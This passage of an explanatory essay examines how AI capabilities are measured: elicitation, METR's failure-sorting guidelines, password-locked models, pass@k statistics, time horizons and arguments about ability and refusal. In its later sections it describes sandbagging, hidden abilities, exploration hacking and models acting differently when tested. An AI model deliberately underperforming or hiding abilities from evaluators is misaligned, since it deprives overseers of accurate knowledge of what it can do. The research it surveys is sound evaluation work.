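Li and Liu also warn against using the type of training to judge whether it brought out an existing capability or added a new one. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations from a stronger model can teach a model methods it would never have found on its own, and reinforcement learning with a heavy penalty may do little except make existing answers more common.

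#### Is the fine-tuned model the same model?

Harding and Sharadin avoid part of the problem by treating a fine-tuned model as a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues also leave fine-tuning out of their definition of having a capability, although they use fine-tuning to look for capabilities that no known prompt brings out. The table compares what these views imply about the original model.

| What makes the model succeed | *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* | Greenblatt and colleagues | Harding and Sharadin |
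|---|---|---|---|
| Only a prompt with a secret password | Capable | Capable | Capable |
| Only a prompt with a dictionary | Probably not capable | Not capable | Apparently capable |
| Only fine-tuning on 50 examples | Capable, if the ability was latent | Not capable | Not capable, but the new model is |

The last row matters most in practice. If a company keeps a model's weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, customers can't use an ability that only fine-tuning brings out. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with 50 examples can fine-tune the model and use the ability, whether or not we call the result a new model. Calling it a new model is a consistent way to count models, but it leaves out how easy the new model is to make, which a company would want to know before publishing the weights.

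### Sorting the failures

An evaluator applying the elicitation definition has to decide when to stop eliciting. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has written guidelines for this, which are meant to help the evaluator estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work without doing all of that work. The evaluator first gives the model suitable tools and basic training in following instructions, then sorts the remaining failures into three groups.

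- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the software cuts off the end of the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an answer without checking it even though it has plenty of time left.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or struggle to use information from earlier in a long task.
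- **Trade-offs** have an easy fix for one task that might cause trouble on another. A model that checks every step may run out of time, but a model that checks less may make more mistakes.

The evaluator works on a practice set and a test set of tasks. On the practice set, the evaluator tries to remove all three kinds of failure, but may stop after dealing with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. On the test set, the evaluator must still correct every spurious failure but leaves the real ones in the score. The evaluator may either correct trade-offs or leave them in the score, after making a reasonable effort to fix them on the practice set.

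Suppose a model succeeds on 40 of 100 test tasks, and that 25 of the 60 failures are spurious. The guidelines allow the evaluator to fix the problem and run the task again, patch the error and continue from that point, or count the task as a success. Counting all 25 as successes gives a score of 65%. But if the model would have completed only 15 of them after a repair, the score should be 55%. Running the tasks again gives a more accurate score, while counting them as successes takes less work and makes the evaluator less likely to underestimate the model.

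Sorting failures this way gives a practical test of whether elicitation reveals an ability or adds one. If a small correction would be enough to fix a failure, the failure is spurious and the model already had the ability. The signs listed in the guidelines include that an attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot the mistake, and that it should keep happening in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard a task is probably has a bad habit, whereas one that errs in both directions may be unable to judge difficulty.

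These signs are plausible, but METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation with them or confirmed by experiment that the three groups behave differently. The classification also leaves some room for judgment, so a company that wanted a low score could label spurious failures as real. To make this harder, the guidelines require a written explanation of each failure, which an outsider can check against the record of what the model did. They also suggest testing the whole procedure on a model with a deliberately hidden ability.

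### Models with a hidden ability

With an ordinary model, it is hard to know whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or added it. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by hiding abilities that they knew were there. They built "password-locked" models, which do a task well if the prompt contains a password and badly if it doesn't. They made them in three steps:

1. Train a model to do the task well.
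2. Train a smaller, weaker model to imitate its answers. The weaker model attempts the task but often fails.
3. Train a copy of the stronger original model to give good answers when the prompt contains the password, and to imitate the weaker model when it doesn't.

The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without the password by fine-tuning the model on good demonstrations from another source, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. For most tasks they used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were already small in 2024. They measured success by the proportion of problems the model got right under greedy decoding.

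| Task | Problems | Result of fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Close to the score with the password, after very few demonstrations |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Close to the score with the password, after very few demonstrations |
| Explaining a bug in a program | 3,726 | Quick improvement, but well below the score with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Close to the score with the password, after a few hundred demonstrations |

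On tasks that required long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so this is strong evidence that the demonstration revealed an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because a single letter contains much less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

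Some of the other results are also hard to explain as teaching. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models ended up outperforming it. Even training on answers from the weak model they had learned to imitate slightly improved their scores on two of the four tasks. Demonstrations in one area also often unlocked others. For example, a model trained on one branch of mathematics recovered its performance in the rest. This often happened even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password.

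But models trained on Llama 7B's poor demonstrations often still performed far below what they could do with the password. An evaluator who saw only the improvement might have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

#### When nobody can write a demonstration

Carlsmith's blue banana is a task that people can check but not do. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a similar situation using reinforcement learning with no good demonstrations. In one method, the locked model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all, and after each round the researchers trained it on the best 64.

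The method recovered most of the hidden performance in writing programs and explaining bugs, as long as the locked model's visible answers were already good enough. It worked less well in mathematics, where the weak model was so bad that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution by imitating it. When the researchers locked a model so that it produced random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning failed completely.

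This is what we should expect from Li and Liu's account. Training can make a rare success common, but it can't reward a success that never occurs. The result also shows that the elicitation definition can give the wrong answer. The locked model with random output could do the task, as the password would have shown immediately, but 32,000 checked answers gave no sign of this. The second commenter's definition gives the right answer in principle, because a small set of good demonstrations would have been enough to bring out the ability, even if the tester had no way to obtain them.

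Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why real hidden abilities might be harder to find. Their locked models had just been trained on good answers, so the ability may have been unusually easy to bring out. The weak answers were also imitations of good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point to improve on. And a real model's behaviour might depend on its circumstances in a more complicated way than a locked model's depends on a password.

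To test whether their method of locking was too superficial, they also trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Some of these models learned the task first and the password later, while others trained with the password from the beginning. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as much data, but the total was still small.

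More recent work hides abilities in ways that are harder to undo. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 models with abilities hidden in four ways: a prompt telling the model to answer badly, a password, reinforcement learning, or a password followed by "circuit breaking". Circuit breaking also changes the model's internal activity when the password is absent, which is meant to prevent testers from unlocking the model by adjusting only its outputs.

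*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses password-locked and circuit-broken models. It reports that testers can recover part of the hidden ability by writing the beginning of the model's response. This takes no training or demonstrations, so it is hard to argue that the method adds an ability unless the opening words contain part of the answer. In all these experiments, the researchers hid the ability themselves. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) considers whether a model might avoid making successful attempts during reinforcement learning because it recognises the purpose of the training.

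### How much elicitation changes the results

Hidden passwords are artificial, but ordinary elicitation can also have large effects. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR in which performance on some tasks that required a series of actions depended much more on the elicitation than on the model version. A model that fails when it gets a plain question and no tools often succeeds when testers add tools and better prompts. *Frontier Lag* concludes that a claim about capability that leaves out how the testers elicited it is only a claim about "a testing configuration".

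Rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares two ways of scoring models on several paraphrases of each question. "Latent" capability is the proportion of questions a model gets right in at least one wording, while "reliable" capability counts only those it gets right consistently. The gap was generally widest for models of middling ability. It narrowed for stronger models but didn't disappear.

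The latent score resembles the elicitation definition because one successful wording is enough, but luck can raise it a lot. Suppose a model guesses independently at random among four options and gets ten paraphrases of each question. It will be right at least once on 94% of the questions, while its reliable score will be close to zero. The gap between the two scores may therefore include lucky guesses as well as knowledge that the model fails to use.

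The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to elicit an ability as proof that the model lacks it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a positive control, which means trying the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. Password-locked models are suitable because their makers know what they can do.

Suppose we initially think a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and that the elicitation procedure never finds an ability that isn't there. If the procedure succeeds on 9 out of 10 models known to have the ability, a failure lowers the probability that this model has it from 50% to about 9%. If it succeeds on only 2 out of 10, a failure lowers the probability only to 44%. Both calculations assume that the ability is as easy to elicit from the model under test as from the models known to have it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot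 Prove* points out that a failure is weaker evidence than this if the model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

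## Counting repeated attempts in evaluations

People who disagree about whether the model with 2 successes in 1,000 attempts can solve its programming problem tend to quote different statistics. Suppose the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p* = 0.002.

- The chance of success on one attempt (pass@1) is *p* itself, or 0.2%.
- The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is pass@k. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>, and pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. For 1,000 attempts this is 1 − 0.998<sup>1000</sup>, or about 86%.
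- The chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which some researchers write as pass^k, is *p*<sup>k</sup>. For just two attempts it is already only 4 in a million.

The table compares the statistics for eight attempts.

| Success rate *p* | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.000001% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

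A model that succeeds 90% of the time seems able to do the task by most ordinary standards, but it succeeds on eight attempts in a row less than half the time. A company that wants a 90% chance of eight successes in a row needs a model with a success rate of 98.7%.

As *k* grows, pass@k approaches 100% for every model whose chance of success on each attempt, *p*, is above zero, so in the limit it agrees with the thin reading. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed approaches zero unless *p* is exactly 1, which matches Brown's requirement that some action guarantee success. Neither limit separates a good model from UNIFORM, so both statistics are useful only with a stated, realistic *k*.

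### What the 86% assumes

There is an 86% chance that at least one of the 1,000 programs works, but someone still has to find it. A computer can do that by running the tests. Without tests, an engineer who picks a program at random still has only a 0.2% chance of getting one that works.

For questions with short answers, agreement between attempts can partly replace a checker. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and gives no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the most common answer in 100 attempts will almost always be right. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help when the right answer turns up only twice in 1,000 attempts.

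The attempts also have to be independent. If testers used the same seed each time, they would get 1,000 copies of one program, which would have a 0.2% chance of working.

Putting a benchmark's average score into the pass@k formula is an easy mistake to make. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 0.2% across 1,000 problems. If its chance is 0.2% on every problem, it will solve about 86% of them given 1,000 attempts at each. If it always solves two of the problems and never solves the others, it will still solve only 0.2%. Evaluators therefore need to calculate pass@k for each problem before averaging.

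### Estimating pass@k from a sample

Evaluators don't know *p*, but they can estimate it as *c*/*n* by running the model *n* times and counting *c* successes. Putting this estimate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. If *p* is 10% and they run the model ten times, the true pass@10 is 65%, but this method gives an average of 49%. This happens because pass@k rises more and more slowly as *p* increases, so overestimating *p* raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

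*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* gives an estimator without this bias:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, so the fraction is the proportion of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. With 3 successes in 200 samples and *k* = 10, the fraction simplifies to (190 × 189 × 188) / (200 × 199 × 198), or about 0.857. The estimate of pass@10 is therefore about 14%.

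The estimator works best when *n* is much larger than *k*. If the two are equal, there is only one possible group of *k* attempts, and the estimate is 100% if it contains a success and zero otherwise. For the model with 2 successes in 1,000 attempts, the estimate of pass@1,000 would be 100%. The 86% figure comes from treating 0.2% as the true success rate, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%, which would put the true pass@1,000 anywhere from about 20% to more than 99%.

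### What failure shows

If all *n* attempts fail, the model's success rate *p* may still be above zero. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any *p* for which *n* failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest *p* they can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so it is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 1,000 failures in a row, the success rate could still be about 0.3%.

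If the true success rate were 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Testers who fail 1,000 times therefore can't rule out that someone else would probably succeed in the same number of attempts. A company would need about three million test conversations without a leak to show that its chatbot leaks a customer record in fewer than one conversation in a million. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of prompt the company had tested.

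*The Flexibility Trap* (2026), a study of language models that can generate tokens in any order, suggests that a problem lies beyond a model's reasoning boundary if the model keeps failing "despite a vast sampling budget". This use of "boundary" is reasonable as long as the budget is stated, because the failures can show only that the success rate is low.

### Does a high pass@k show ability?

Many researchers use pass@k to measure what a model could do rather than what it usually does. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes the metric as testing "whether the correct reasoning path exists anywhere within the model's output distribution". Its experiments allowed only eight attempts, which is a far more demanding standard than the physical possibility this description seems to suggest.

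The main dispute is about reinforcement learning in which a computer checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way with the base models they started from, on tasks in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at *k* = 128.

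For example, suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model's average pass@k | Trained model's average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in a training run where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On a hard mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. They concluded that the training made correct answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning, and that it narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. In Li and Liu's terms, the training elicited capabilities without creating any. Training on a stronger model's written solutions,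 by contrast, raised pass@k at every *k*.

Their conclusion depends on counting a problem as within the base model's abilities if the model solves it once in a few hundred attempts. They say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness. They acknowledge that with an "astronomically large" *k*, even choosing tokens uniformly at random, as UNIFORM does, would produce a correct solution. They reply that the base models succeeded at realistic values of *k*, such as 128 or 1,024.

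#### Lucky answers

Even with a realistic *k*, a model can succeed by luck when the checker looks only at the final answer. In the American competition AIME, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt, but a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the model's correct answers came from valid reasoning by reading its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. In a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had answered 25 correctly at least once but in less than 5% of attempts. For 24 of these, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. The same was true of 5 out of 6 AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. These checks suggest that most of the successes were real, though the AIME sample is very small.

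Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that luck matters much more than this. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is right and a second language model, the judge, approves the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer. The calculation is otherwise the same. If the judge approved only 1 of the 3 successes in 200 samples, the estimate for ten attempts would fall from 14% to 5%.

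On two years of AIME problems, the base model again caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every *k* up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they came out after the base model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and the training brought no improvement on a set that included a lot of physics.

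Lucky answers also don't easily explain the programming results. A program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess, yet Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming. The evidence is mixed, however, because Wen and colleagues point to another study in which a trained model kept its lead on programming problems.

#### Can the judge recognise bad reasoning?

CoT-Pass@K needs a second checker. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested whether this checker works. They changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems and left the final answers unchanged. Three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues had used, approved the altered solutions about as often as the originals.

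| Judge | Approved originals | Approved solutions with a changed number |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 98% |
| R1-distill (the original judge) | 90% | 92% |

Two of the judges had sharply higher rejection rates only when the final answer was wrong, and the original judge accepted most wrong answers as well. CoT-Pass@K also made little difference with newer models. Its average gap from ordinary pass@k fell from 19.7 points for an earlier generation of models to 4.1 for a current one.

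This weakens the reply to Yue and colleagues, because nobody can be sure that the judge was removing lucky answers. It doesn't refute the reply, because a judge that misses one altered number might still detect a solution with hardly any argument for its answer.

*INFUSER* (2026), which introduces a method for models to improve through self-generated practice, suggests that the crossover doesn't always occur. It reports that the trained model scored higher than its base model at every *k* up to 128 on four sets of mathematics problems, but that the curves crossed at *k* = 4 on a test of general reasoning. The comparison left out multiple-choice tests because guessing among only a few options raises pass@k so much.

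Limiting *k*, the number of attempts, reduces success by guessing. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, so that flawed reasoning has fewer chances to reach the right answer. The right limit surely depends on the task, though. Ten attempts are too many for a question with four options, because guessing would probably succeed, but a model is very unlikely to guess a long program that passes good tests, even in 1,000 attempts.

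If a reliable checker is available, a high pass@k shows that the model and the checker together would tend to solve the problem within *k* attempts. That is a thick ability, like Rosa's ability to open her safe by working through the codes. The score doesn't show that the model can solve the problem on its next attempt. On this view, Yue and colleagues' base models could solve more of the problems than the trained models when given hundreds of checked attempts, while the trained models were better for anyone who wanted one answer.

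### METR's time horizon

Another approach is to fix the success rate and measure how difficult a task the model can do at that rate. METR does this with its time horizon, which measures difficulty by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 50% time horizon of two hours means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

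METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>b</sup>)

where *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2.

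A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply that *b* is about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

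A model with an average success rate of 50% across tasks can have very different chances on each one. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks and could never do the ones it always failed, six attempts per task would raise the share it solved at least once to about 66%. Applying the pass@k formula to the 50% average would give 98%.

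Six failures are weak evidence that a model can never do a task. The approximation 3/*n* is too rough for such a small sample, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 39% on the model's chance of success per attempt. The pattern across many tasks is more informative, since a model with a 39% chance on each would almost certainly have succeeded on some.

METR's older tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. On the original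 plot, the length of tasks the best models could complete had doubled every four months. Results were weaker on tasks that depend more on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes.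 Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The time horizon fits the thick reading, since it depends on how often the model succeeds across repeated attempts at many tasks. But 50% is a low standard for "tends to succeed". An employer would hesitate to say that someone can do a job they fail at half the time. For GPT-5, raising the standard to 80% shortens the horizon by more than four fifths.

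### Ability profiles

Time is a crude measure of difficulty, because two tasks that each take an hour can require very different skills. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes ADeLe, a method that rates each question on 18 scales. The scales cover skills such as logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. Ratings range from 0, which means the question makes no demand of that kind, to a top level of 5 or above.

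The researchers had a language model rate the demands of 16,108 questions on 18 scales, and tested 15 models on those questions. For each scale, they plotted how a model's success changed with the level of demand and estimated its ability from the curve. The 18 estimates form the model's ability profile.

In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where its ability is only 2. This kind of prediction can't be made from an average score alone. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, scored 79.8% on an AIME dataset, but that isn't enough to predict which problems it would solve.

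ADeLe also addresses two complications in counting successes. It rates how hard each question is to guess, so that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't count as the same evidence as a correct answer to an open one. It also rates the volume of work in a question, because a model can score low on a long question even when each step is easy. If a model gets simple sums right 95% of the time, it will get a question containing ten of them fully right only about 60% of the time.

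This method suits claims about general ability, and it allows for degrees. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) gives the example of whether AI can reason. Studies had reached opposite answers because their tests required different levels of the same abilities. A model may tend to succeed on questions at level 2 and fail at level 4, so whether it can reason depends on the level.

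### Requiring success every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models are consistent on easy tasks, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question.

The strictest score is the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, which takes sixteen correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of the six answers, chosen at random, are all correct is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4). This is 1 if all six are correct and 1/3 if five are. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, so one mistake in 24 answers lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

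The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on one attempt, but averaged about 86% on the strict score, which required all sixteen answers to be correct. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small differences between models also grew on the strict score. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strict score.

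These results are better than independent mistakes would produce, because the best models' mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one attempt and 97.9% when one success in four attempts was enough, so it must have got about 2% of the questions wrong nearly every time.

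Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of underlying capability rarely explains the models' failures, because the top models solved at least one question in nearly every family. That is a weak test, since one correct answer out of sixteen, to any of the four questions, is enough to pass. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions together drew 11. It seems more accurate to say that these models can do the task in general but cannot handle some cases.

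The strict score also requires more than the thick reading does. The people who tried the original questions got 90.8% of them right. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with that success rate would get sixteen correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time, yet we would still say that person can count mugs. The researchers didn't test people repeatedly, so their real consistency is unknown. Requiring success on every attempt makes sense for a system that runs without supervision, but most human abilities would not meet that standard of reliability. The questions were also unusually difficult for AI, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of the models they used for selection had answered incorrectly.

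Some of the failures were refusals rather than mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because a model shouldn't refuse such harmless questions. That is fair if the aim is to measure usefulness, but on Harding and Sharadin's account a refusal isn't an attempt and shouldn't count against the model's ability.

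## Whether a model that will not try is still able

In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a problem for the conditional analysis of ability, which defines ability by what would happen if someone tried. Suppose someone offers you a bowl of small red sweets, but you have a pathological aversion to them that prevents you from choosing to take one. If you did choose to take one, you would succeed, because your arm works and the bowl is within reach. The conditional analysis therefore implies that you can take a sweet, but Lehrer concluded that you can't.

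A language model that refuses every request of a certain kind is in a similar position. It might succeed if it tried, but it never does, so an evaluator has no attempts to judge it by.

### Being unable to will and being unable to act

On Estlund's formula, a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. This also seems to imply that you can take a sweet. Estlund welcomes this kind of result when the motives are ordinary. For example, Joe cares so little about other people that he is certain never to try to help his neighbour, but he can help her because he would tend to succeed if he tried.

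The main argument for this view is moral. Bill is so selfish that he can't bring himself to put his rubbish out properly, so he dumps it by the road.

1. Bill is morally required not to dump his rubbish.
2. Nobody is morally required to do something that they are unable to do.
3. So Bill is able not to dump his rubbish, even though he can't bring himself to stop.

Estlund leaves phobias, addictions and compulsions out of this argument. In *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, Wiens (2015) points out that cases like Lehrer's therefore do little to weaken the argument, and objects instead that ordinary motives can also remove ability.

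The objection depends on what it means to "try and not give up". If it means completing every step, too many people count as able. Many people can't do a reverse two-and-a-half somersault from a diving platform because they can't do a backflip, but they might succeed if they completed every step, including the backflip. Requiring only that a person start would count too few people as able. Bill would count as unable to take his rubbish to the bin if he set out every week and dumped it halfway because he couldn't be bothered to go on, though he could easily walk the rest. Wiens therefore proposes that a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she repeatedly tried in good faith.

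Wiens compares two people who fail to write a book. Danny gives up after a week because it is hard work. He hasn't made a good-faith attempt, so he may still be able to write one. Claudia writes excellent prose and works for a year before despair and lack of confidence make her stop. She starts again several times, with the same result. Wiens concludes that Claudia can't write a book. On Estlund's formula, she can if only giving up prevents her from finishing.

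Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, offers two counterexamples to the idea that giving up after serious effort shows inability. Tal, a lawyer, works hard on a book for months, reluctantly returns to the law, and later does the same again. He seems to have decided not to write a book, rather than to be unable to. Janna is morally required to keep her money out of companies in apartheid South Africa. She does so for a long time, which costs her tens of thousands of dollars, and then gives in. If giving in after serious effort shows that she was unable to hold out, then she was not required to, which seems wrong.

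Estlund accepts that strong emotion can sometimes remove ability. A person climbing a very high ladder first reaches rungs she is extremely reluctant to climb but still can. Higher up, she may tremble, hyperventilate or be unable to think straight. Trying harder wouldn't help, so she can't go on. Likewise, if your hand would freeze whenever you reached for one of the red sweets, you can't take one even on Estlund's view.

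Wiens (2016), in *Rejoinder to Estlund*, replies that Tal prefers the law, whereas Claudia fails to do what she most wants to do. Estlund assumes that Janna has a duty and infers that she has the ability, but someone could equally assume that she lacks the ability and infer that she has no duty. This reply is fair and also weakens the argument about Bill. Arguments from duty are also little help with language models, since people who test the models mostly want to know what they could do, not what to blame them for.

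Both definitions concern what would happen if the agent tried, so an agent that never tries can count as able under either. Wiens also mentions, but does not defend, a stricter view that ability requires the motivation to try. The table shows who counts as able, assuming that a lack of motivation is each person's only obstacle.

| Person | Estlund's formula | Wiens's good-faith attempts | The stricter view |
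|---|---|---|---|
| Joe, who never tries | Able | Able | Unable, if he lacks the motivation needed to try |
| Danny, who gives up lightly | Able | Able | Probably able |
| Claudia, who gives up after serious efforts | Able | Unable | Unable |
| Lehrer's person | Able, unless the aversion would make an attempt fail | Unable, if sincere efforts to overcome the aversion would fail | Unable |

### Models that refuse

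A model may leave an ability unused because nobody asks for it. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) gave three models ten everyday situations, such as a conflict or a shortage of time, and asked for either practical advice or a short story. None of the 300 answers solved the problem by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything else without an ordinary cause. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials.

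The study is small, and one person classified all the answers. Listing examples of miracles is also easier than writing a good story around one. But the models clearly could describe such solutions, and nobody could have learned that from the 300 ordinary answers.

Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that a model usually keeps the underlying ability to do tasks that safety training has taught it to refuse. Safety training changes the model's weights far less than the original training did, and the usual methods penalise large departures from the model's earlier behaviour. Further fine-tuning easily undoes safety training, sometimes by accident, and some prompts get round it.

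#### A model that never attempts the task

Suppose the training works so well that no prompt ever produces an attempt. Harding and Sharadin admit this is a problem for their account. It seems natural to say the training has removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They aren't sure this conditional is definitely true or false, because their notion of trying involves so little.

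They suggest that the act conditional analysis, on which a model is able to do a task if some available action would lead to success, could help. They propose that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. A model that always refuses to suggest a chess move can arguably still play chess if it will comment on old games and point out better moves, because it then has an available way to choose good moves. If it refuses to discuss chess at all, it has no such way, and on this analysis it can't play.

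A model that never learned chess could give exactly the same refusals as one that learned but will not play. Both would then count as unable to play, but fifty examples of good moves might get the model that learned chess to play well again while teaching the other almost nothing. Experiments with password-locked models, in which a single demonstration often recovered most of a hidden ability, suggest this difference could be large.

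Southwood (2015), in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, makes a similar distinction about Bill. If Bill could have become less selfish through past effort, his selfishness is a poor excuse. If nothing he did would have changed his selfishness, it is less obvious that he acts wrongly. For a model, the corresponding question is whether anyone, including people other than its developer, could easily change its refusals.

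In practice, evaluators can't establish that a model never attempts a task. As with failures, 1,000 refusals in a row can't rule out an attempt rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, the model would make about 3,000 attempts if users made a million similar requests.

### Models that fail on purpose

Sandbagging is usually harder to notice than refusal because the model appears to attempt the task. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, sandbagging becomes more dangerous when AI systems take on work whose quality people can't reliably judge, such as evaluating research ideas or writing complex software.

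Careful prompts, good tools and thousands of attempts give a model opportunities to succeed, but they don't make it try. If Carlsmith's hypothesis is true, existing training techniques can almost always get the model to try on tasks that people can check, though careful prompting alone may not.

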